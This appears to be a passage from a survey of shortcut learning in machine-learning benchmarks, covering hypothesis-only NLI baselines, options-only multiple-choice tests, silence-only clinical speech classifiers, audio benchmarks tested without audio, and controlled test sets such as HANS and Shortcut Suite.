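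Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text. Without the premises, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% for test examples from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% for other genres, against baselines of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent neural network on the hypotheses alone and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI.

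Many of the words that gave labels away point to habits of the crowd workers:

- Implied hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". A worker who reads about a dog can write a safe implication by calling it an animal.
- Neutral hypotheses contained "tall", "sad", "popular" and "because", which add a plausible detail that the premise doesn't mention.
- Contradictions contained "nobody", "no" and "nothing", and also "sleeping", since a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity in a photo caption. "Cat" was on the list too, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

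In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The instructions that SNLI's makers gave their workers may partly explain these patterns. They used "There are animals outdoors" as the example of an implied sentence.

Length was also a cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were implied. But even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the 67% must come from many small cues added together, and deleting a few suspicious words from the dataset would not have fixed the problem.

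Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, and their model beat the majority baseline on six. Their results also show that leaks can come from sources other than crowd workers' habits. In the dataset FN+, a program generated hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise, and bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The network seems to have learned that broken grammar means "not implied". Among the examples they checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labeled "implied" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled "not implied".

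In another dataset, SPR, the hypotheses were claims such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". Without the premise, the network got 86.6% of these right, against a baseline of 65.4%, and beat the best published result for models that had the premise (80.6%). Anyone who knows what a campaign is can judge the second claim without the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the regularity is true of the world and would hold in other data. Even so, the dataset mostly doesn't test what it is supposed to test.

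Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on NLI data that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models seem to share some patterns.

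### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options, with 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 picked the right option 58.5% of the time, 33 percentage points above the baseline. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

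One possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test. If so, they should be able to name the letter of the right answer even when all four options are identical or blank, but on such prompts they beat the baseline in only one case, and barely. In a second test, the models were given each option on its own and had to judge whether it was correct. If a model accepted k options including the right one, it scored 1/k, as if it had guessed among them. On ARC and MMLU these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models were apparently comparing the options. Comparison could, for example, single out an even number among three odd ones.

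A more favorable explanation is that models infer the missing question. LLaMA-2 could sometimes do this on ARC. In 43 cases, it invented a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the right option. In 42% of these cases, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models that could reason in writing before answering. All 12 scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning hardly helped.

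Judging by their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow strategies, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model then answered correctly, compared with 9% where it answered wrongly. This evidence is only moderately strong, because a model may have seen the questions in training and its written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer. However, the reasoning passed three standard checks, including one for whether it mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

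If a model can answer a multiple-choice question without seeing it, the options may have a flaw that the benchmark's designers should repair. But if the model works out the question from a good set of options, there may be nothing to fix. One of the questions asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

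*BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction to audit questions automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone, then guess the question. The audit flags a question only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. This should flag fewer sound questions than an options-only test, but it will miss a shallow cue when the models also happen to guess the question correctly.

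Other repairs change how the options are presented. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a method that pools the options of many questions into one list and has the model match an answer to each question. With 20 four-option questions, the list would have 80 entries, and a blind guess would be right about 1% of the time instead of 25%. An odd one out among four options is also much harder to spot among 80. A simpler precaution is to have models reason before they see the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models perform elsewhere as long as this was done.

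### Detecting illness from silence

In clinical speech data, researchers can remove the speech and keep the silence, much as others have done with recordings of synthetic speech. The best-known result comes from the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a picture of a kitchen scene. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues used the transcripts' time stamps to cut out all speech, then joined the remaining silences. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to make the diagnosis from up to 35 seconds of this audio, and it was right 98.9% of the time.

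They compared this with a Mandarin dataset and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, two collections of Pitt recordings whose makers had removed noise and evened out the volume. They also cleaned the original Pitt recordings.

| Recordings | Accuracy, whole recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
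| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

About 80% therefore seems to be a normal result for whole recordings, and the 97.2% on the original Pitt recordings was inflated. The silence-only scores in the other rows are close to what guessing would score. Liu and colleagues took one recording per person from 168 patients and 99 controls, so always answering "Alzheimer's" on the Pitt data would score about 63%. The silence-only score is noticeably above the guessing baseline only on ADReSSo, where the two groups are nearly equal in size, and a small leak may remain there.

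One objection is that pauses can be symptoms. Parkinson's disease, for example, can make it difficult to find words, so a classifier that responds to long pauses might be detecting the illness. Silence would then be part of the core feature, and a high silence-only score would count in the classifier's favor.

The objection doesn't explain the Pitt result. Liu and colleagues joined the silences together, which discarded the length of each pause, although the total amount of silence may still have carried some information. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% when noise was removed and the volume levelled, even though this doesn't change the length of the pauses. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It still identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin data. This may be partly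 because interviewers speak differently to a patient with dementia, but the simplest explanation is that both voices share the same background noise.

The answer is less clear for other datasets. A better test would give one classifier only the durations of the pauses and another only the sound of silences of equal length. Pauses may be a symptom if the first classifier does well, but if the second does, it is probably detecting differences between the recordings.

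Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five clinical datasets. They cite Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2023), who found that classifiers for dysarthria trained on the UA-Speech and TORGO datasets often learned the recording environment rather than the disorder. Jouaiti and Ma used a voice-detection program to find the silent stretches, and also tried the first second of each recording, which in TORGO contains no speech 85% of the time. The table gives the F1-scores of a classifier that used the output of wav2vec 2.0.

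| Dataset | Task | Speakers | Full recording | First second | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

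Classifiers given only the silences did as well as those given the full recording in three datasets, but clearly worse in the two on Parkinson's disease. In MDVR-KCL the silence score is about chance level, so the classifier needed information from outside the silences. The 0.89 for UCLASS, the dataset of people who stutter, is a score for identifying the recording site, not for detecting an illness.

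The depression scores are less impressive than they look, because only 66 of the 275 people in DAIC-WOZ were depressed. A classifier that always answered "not depressed" would have a weighted F1-score of about 0.66. Classifiers score only slightly higher than that, whether they are given just the silence or the full recording.

TORGO is the most worrying case, but also the smallest. Jouaiti and Ma set aside about a fifth of the speakers for testing, or about three people in TORGO, which is too few for the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 to mean anything. The high score for silence still needs an explanation. Noise removal lowered the score in the table to 0.71, which suggests that background noise contributed. The voice detector may also have mistaken some weak dysarthric speech for silence. Differences in recording level are not enough to explain the result, because silence scored 0.92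 with another set of acoustic features after the researchers had levelled the volume.

Small test groups make other results erratic too. On MDVR-KCL, with a third set of features, noise removal raised the score for silence from 0.52 to 0.87. It should have lowered the score if the classifier depended on background noise. The test group had about seven speakers, which is too few to tell whether the increase is more than chance.

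Speaker traits, as well as recording conditions, can leak a diagnosis. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, point out that patients and controls may differ in age, gender or accent, which a classifier can detect from speech. They recommend comparing any speech-based classifier with one that receives only these traits as input. A silence-only test would miss this leak because the cues are in the speech itself.

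### Audio questions without the audio

Audio language models answer written questions about a recording, and many benchmarks for them are multiple choice. Shortcuts can therefore come from the written questions as well as the recordings. For example, the benchmark MMAU includes a question about the source of "the moo sound", and anyone can answer "a cow" without hearing the clip.

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight audio language models with and without the audio on MMAU, which covers speech, music and other sounds, and on two harder benchmarks, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. For the test without audio, they omitted the clip instead of replacing it with silence, because earlier work had found that a silent clip can itself disturb a model's answers. They also tested the text-only language models that the audio models were built from. The table shows average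 accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-only language models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% |

Foo and colleagues report that models keep 60–72% of their score without any audio, but this overstates how much the models can answer without listening, because random guessing alone would earn 36–52% of the original score. Subtracting the chance score from the scores with and without audio gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, the models kept 45% of their advantage over guessing on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro, which is still a lot for tests of listening.

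The text gave away more answers to music questions than to speech questions. Without the audio, the models' scores fell from 65.9% to 47.1% on MMAU's music questions and from 67.2% to 39.5% on its speech questions. On MMAU-Pro's questions about non-speech sounds, the score fell only from 44.5% to 41.6%. The models may have been answering from the text even when they had the audio, or they may have been unable to recognize the sounds the questions were about.

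Training on audio sometimes improved a model's accuracy on benchmark questions even when the audio was removed. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU with no audio, while the language model it was built from scored 45.5%. A likely reason is that its training questions resembled those in the benchmark, so it learned which answers tend to be right. Other models, such as DeSTA-2.5, showed no such gain.

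Foo and colleagues also cut the clips into two to five pieces and tested each piece separately. Of the questions that a model got right only with audio, it answered about 96% correctly from at least one piece. They conclude that the benchmarks rarely require a model to follow a whole recording. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model gets several attempts at each question. With five pieces and four options, independent random guesses would include at least one right answer in 76% of cases.

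To make questions harder to answer without audio, MMAU-Pro added more plausible wrong answers, with up to ten options per question, and questions that require longer reasoning. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) reports that text-only language models scored 16–30% on it, compared with scores from the high 20s to the low 40s on older benchmarks, and concludes that language knowledge alone cannot solve it. Foo and colleagues later found that one text-only model, Qwen3-30B, reached 41.0% on the multiple-choice questions, and that Audio Flamingo 3 reached 44.1% without audio, against 52.7% with it. The changes helped on average, but they were much less effective against some models that the original paper had not tested without audio.

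Newer benchmarks often include a text-only test, but the results need careful interpretation. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, reports 41.0% for a small text-only model, compared with about 23% for random guessing and 49% to 53% for most audio models. Two other text-only models scored near chance, but they refused to answer 32% and 53% of the questions because there was no audio, and each refusal counted as wrong. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that the questions require audio.

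*MedMosaic* (2026), which covers medical audio, reports that three models did substantially worse without the sound, which shows that audio contributes to the scores. Comparing the scores without audio with chance shows how much the text alone helps models answer correctly. These scores can be well above chance even when removing the audio causes a large drop. On MMAU, accuracy falls by 24 points without the audio but is still almost 20 points above chance.

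### Why a success does not convict the model

A successful partial-input test shows that the remaining input contains cues to the label, but not that a model given the full input relies on them. A hypothesis-only classifier has to use cues in the hypothesis, whereas a normal natural language inference (NLI) model can also use the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets to find out whether ordinary NLI models use the leak. They called an example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise, then tested three ordinary models on both groups. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

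The easy and hard groups are the aligned and conflicting examples for the hypothesis-only rule, with r = 0.67. Weighting the group scores accordingly gives 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 86.6, almost exactly DIIN's overall 86.5%. A model that always followed the rule would have scored 0% on the hard examples. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have been using the premise much of the time. The gap of about 21 points between the groups is compatible with some reliance on the leak but, like any such gap, doesn't prove it.

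Editing the premise tests more directly whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a hypothesis-only model labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became right. Models trained on complete examples could follow the change, even though cues in the hypothesis still matched the old label. Balepur and Rudinger ran a similar check on 820 multiple-choice questions in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) and found no sign that 12 language models relied on options-only cues when they could also see the question.

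Neither result shows that all models ignore such leaks. Whether a model uses a leak depends on how strong the leak is and how difficult the real task is for that model, and both can vary between datasets. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, therefore tests separately whether a cue predicts the label and whether the judge uses it. The second test moves the cue within the same example and leaves the error where it was, so if the judge's answer changes, only the cue can be responsible.

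The interviewer experiment on the Pitt corpus is also stronger evidence than the silence-only test, where the model could learn only from silence. In the interviewer experiment, the model was trained on the participants' speech, including any symptoms in it, and still learned something that worked on the interviewer's voice.

Comparing total scores with and without the missing input can hide changes in individual answers. The difference is the share of examples that the full input turns from wrong to right, minus the share it turns from right to wrong. On MMAU, audio turned 29.1% of the answers from wrong to right and about 5.1% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 24 points. The 39.5% that were right both times are ambiguous, because a model may have used the audio to reach an answer it would have given without it.

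### Why a failure does not clear the data

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input model does no better than chance on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets with a very simple shortcut that the partial-input test cannot detect.

In one of them, they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the pair determines the label:

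| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implied | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, someone who sees only the A or only the B still has three equally likely labels to choose from. The label depends on the pair, as it did in the XOR data. On a dataset of only these pairs, a hypothesis-only model and a premise-only model would each score 33%, while a model given both parts can score 100% without understanding a sentence.

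The same thing could happen in a clinic. Suppose a hospital records female patients and male controls in a noisy room, and male patients and female controls in a quiet one, with equal numbers in all four groups. A silence-only classifier can identify the room, but half of the people recorded in each room are patients, so its diagnoses are right 50% of the time. A classifier given only the speaker's sex does no better. But a classifier given the whole recording can diagnose everybody correctly by combining the room noise with the pitch of the voice, which indicates sex. Ferrer and colleagues give a related warning that recording conditions may still correlate with the diagnosis in the speech, even when a classifier can't predict the diagnosis from the silences.

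Feng and colleagues also looked for a joint cue in real data. Their hypothesis-only model, based on BERT, got 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. In one case, the noun "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in the training data tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard this as a shortcut, since a person would find the noun useless. That is debatable, because "camera" does give some information about the scene, but a model that needs only one noun is certainly not using the whole premise.

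A test can also miss a shortcut because the model is too weak or handles the reduced input badly. Given only SNLI's hypotheses, fastText reaches 67.0% accuracy, and BERT, a stronger model, reaches 70.1%. The options-only scores of current language models are likewise minimums, because a better prompt might raise them.

This is a problem for researchers who use partial-input models to filter a dataset as they build it. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday situations, uses wrong answers selected so that a group of simple classifiers, some given only part of the input, could not tell them from the right ones. BERT, given the full input, then solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues suspect that such filtering makes a dataset just difficult enough to defeat the filter.

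Filtering can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues considered keeping only the hard examples in SNLI, but removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in implied and neutral hypotheses. A model could then learn to treat "no" as a sign that there is no contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

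## Controlled test sets for text

Researchers test which rule a model follows when it has the whole input by writing examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known such test set for text is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

### HANS and word overlap

HANS covers three rules that would lead a model to answer "implied" because the premise and hypothesis share words:

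- **Lexical overlap:** a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

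A constituent is a kind of subsequence, and a subsequence is a kind of word overlap. To keep the results for the three rules separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each rule's examples any that also fit a narrower rule.

They expected models trained on MNLI to learn these rules because very few of its examples contradict them. The last two columns of the table show how BERT did on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

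| Rule | Supporting examples in MNLI | Contradicting examples in MNLI | BERT on aligned HANS examples | BERT on conflicting HANS examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule are less than 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so getting them all wrong barely lowers a model's training accuracy. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, about negation, and still use the overlap rule for other examples.

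McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five aligned and five conflicting, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in total. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". The templates also let them control other cues. A model could reject "The book read the student" whatever the premise, because books don't read, so the researchers chose words that made every sentence plausible. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test required.

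BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its average on HANS was about 55%, close to chance, but this combined about 97% on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer with 12% on examples where it gives the wrong one. Three older models scored lower overall on the second group, including one that received the grammatical structure of each sentence as input.

BERT's few correct answers came mostly from certain constructions. It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% right with conjunctions, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 49% right when the hypothesis was the clause after "if" or a similar word.

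BERT probably knew enough grammar for the task, since earlier work had found that it can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the failure mainly to MNLI, which has few examples showing how grammar affects what follows from a sentence.

To test this explanation, they retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS. BERT then reached 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But a model could score this well on HANS by memorising the thirty templates, so they also ran the experiment with some templates withheld from training.

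The extra training had mixed results. BERT got 100% of the subject-object swaps right even when it had seen none in training. But when the researchers withheld the aligned passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained many passives labeled "not implied", so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from the passive to that label. On another team's test, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised accuracy on short conflicting examples from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

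### One hundred runs of the same training

The 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much such results vary. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Across all the conflicting examples for lexical overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Results on the other five parts of HANS were reasonably consistent.

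Scores therefore varied by 1.2 points on the ordinary test but by 66 points on a simple question of grammar. Someone who fine-tuned BERT once and tested it on swaps could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it mostly handles it, depending on the run. A comparison between two architectures needs several runs of each, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

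The models also seem to have reached different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that did well on the overlap examples and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so moving gradually from the weights of one group to those of the other means passing through weights with a higher loss. Training can settle in either basin, and the MNLI score does not indicate which one.

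### Unfamiliar grammar and doubtful labels

A model can also fail on a conflicting example because it can't handle the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 94% on MNLI pairs whose premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, but only 56% on the controlled test set HANS. BERT-base dropped from 82.5% to 12.9%. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large's accuracy was only 3.5 points higher on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones, which by itself would suggest that the model hardly uses the overlap shortcut. The difference on HANS was 43.7 points.

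The MNLI pairs may be too easy, however. Half of the training examples that contradict the overlap rule can be solved by checking for a negation, and a hypothesis with a few new words may also contain a "not". Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain why nearly all the errors occur on examples with one label. A model confused by the grammar would make mistakes with both labels. BERT-base got 99.2% of the aligned HANS examples right, even though those examples also use constructions such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors". Perhaps the models use grammar where they have learned from MNLI how it affects the label, and rely on overlap elsewhere. The low HANS scores would then be good evidence that the shortcut exists, but a poor estimate of how often models use it in ordinary text.

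People find HANS difficult too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in earlier work, while three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%. The crowd figure excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one of ten easy control questions. But the workers scored 75% on aligned examples and 77% on conflicting ones, so they evidently weren't using the overlap rule. The human results support HANS mainly because of this balance, since if people had scored 95% and 55%, the conflicting examples might have been harder.

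Some labels are debatable. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is neutral. But a listener would normally assume that the help went one way, and might call the sentence a contradiction. HANS avoids the problem by using only two labels, "implied" and "not implied", with the second covering both "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that picks among the three original labels at random therefore gets 33% of the aligned examples right and 67% of the conflicting ones. Its average is still 50%, but for such a model, 67% on the conflicting examples alone is no better than chance.

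Ordinary test sets have doubtful labels too. All 100 models in *BERTs of a feather* got the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 test examples wrong. One of these examples is officially labelled "implied", even though the hypothesis adds "said the report" and the premise mentions no report.

### Edited copies and whole-set scoring

Researchers can edit existing examples instead of writing sentences from templates. The edits change the right answer but leave most of the text the same, so the grammar stays close to that of the model's training data.

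In 2019, Niven and Kao studied a test of argument comprehension in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average of untrained people, but it could guess many of the answers from words such as "not".

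Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so any model that looks only at the two assumptions scores exactly 50%. BERT's best score fell to 53%. This design removes every cue in the assumptions at once, including cues that nobody has thought of. It can't remove a cue that depends on the claim and the assumption together, such as a match between their negations.

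Two other projects used smaller edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton created counterfactually augmented data by having crowd workers change film reviews and NLI examples just enough to make a different label correct. Models trained on either the originals or the edited versions did badly on the other set. Matt Gardner and a large group of collaborators created contrast sets by having experts write several small variations of each test example, usually with a different label. Across ten datasets, accuracy was lower on the variations than on the originals, by up to 25%.

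Contrast sets also allow a stricter score, in which a model gets credit only if it answers every example in a set correctly. A model that has a 90% chance of getting each example right, independently of the others, has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of getting a whole set of four right. Random guessing between two labels has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance.

The errors in a set are rarely independent, because the examples share most of their words. In sets of four, a model with 90% accuracy per example can score anywhere from 60% on whole sets (if no set contains more than one error) to 90% (if all the errors fall in the same sets). The important case for detecting shortcuts is a model that follows a cue which stays the same throughout the set. It gives all four examples the same label, so if two have one label and two have the other, it scores 50% per example but 0% on whole sets. A low whole-set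 score alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, since scattered ordinary mistakes also lower it.

### Larger models and longer training

The HANS experiments used BERT-base, which soon had larger successors. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared two sizes of several models after one and six passes through the training data. The table shows the median results over six runs on MNLI and on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The last column is the mean of the aligned and conflicting scores.

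| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, aligned | HANS, conflicting | HANS, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
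| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut as the gap between accuracy on aligned examples and accuracy on conflicting ones. Longer training shrank BERT-base's gap from 93.7 points to 18.5, but the mean of the two accuracies stayed close to chance. The model had stopped answering "implied" to nearly everything without learning when that answer was correct. RoBERTa, by contrast, kept its accuracy on the aligned examples while it gained on the conflicting ones.

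The improvement during training fits the XOR simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which a network learned the shortcut first and the core feature later if there were enough exceptions to the shortcut. It fits the maximum-margin account less well, since Puli and colleagues' linear model still relied on its shortcut after 50,000 passes. Again, most of the change did not show in the MNLI score. Between its first and sixth pass, RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the conflicting examples but only 1.2 points on MNLI.

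Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of larger models comes from pretraining. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the smaller versions. The difference was 4–8% on sentences to which language models assign high probability and 15–33% on unlikely sentences. A model that predicts unlikely text better may also learn more from the few exceptions in MNLI, but the experiment doesn't establish that link.

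RoBERTa-large had nearly solved one part of one controlled test set, but similar models still had trouble with word overlap in other tasks. PAWS tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing when they share nearly all their words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The best model, ELECTRA-large, recognised 93.7% of the true paraphrases but only 42.0% of the false ones. In reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues had crowd workers rephrase questions to share more words with a passage, then tested whether models could tell which questions the passage answered. Using a larger model raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from about 55% to 72%, but training for longer made almost no difference.

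### Shortcut Suite

Large language models can do NLI from a prompt alone, so they don't need to learn MNLI's regularities through fine-tuning. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested whether they take the same shortcuts anyway. Their Shortcut Suite covers six. Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent come from HANS, with 3,000 examples each. The researchers made the other three by changing 3,000 ordinary MNLI examples:

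- **Negation:** they added a true but irrelevant statement with a negation to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at various places, which moves the relevant words.
- **Style:** they had a program rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible.

The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt. Where there are two figures, the first is for aligned examples and the second for conflicting ones. Chance is about 33% for the sets made from MNLI.

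| Test set | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 54.3% |
| Lexical overlap | 96.7% / 100.0% | 81.3% / 97.7% | 94.3% / 96.8% | 99.0% / 42.2% |
| Subsequence | 95.8% / 73.5% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 99.7% / 39.9% | 99.7% / 6.0% |
| Constituent | 96.7% / 80.0% | 77.9% / 47.2% | 83.9% / 11.1% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 59.7% | 54.6% |
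| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 64.0% | 53.8% |

The stronger models no longer confused who did what to whom, the failure HANS is best known for exposing. But LLaMA3-70B was right on only 11.1% of the conflicting constituent examples, such as the pair "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited". GPT-4 got 80.0% of these right and 73.5% of the conflicting subsequence examples.

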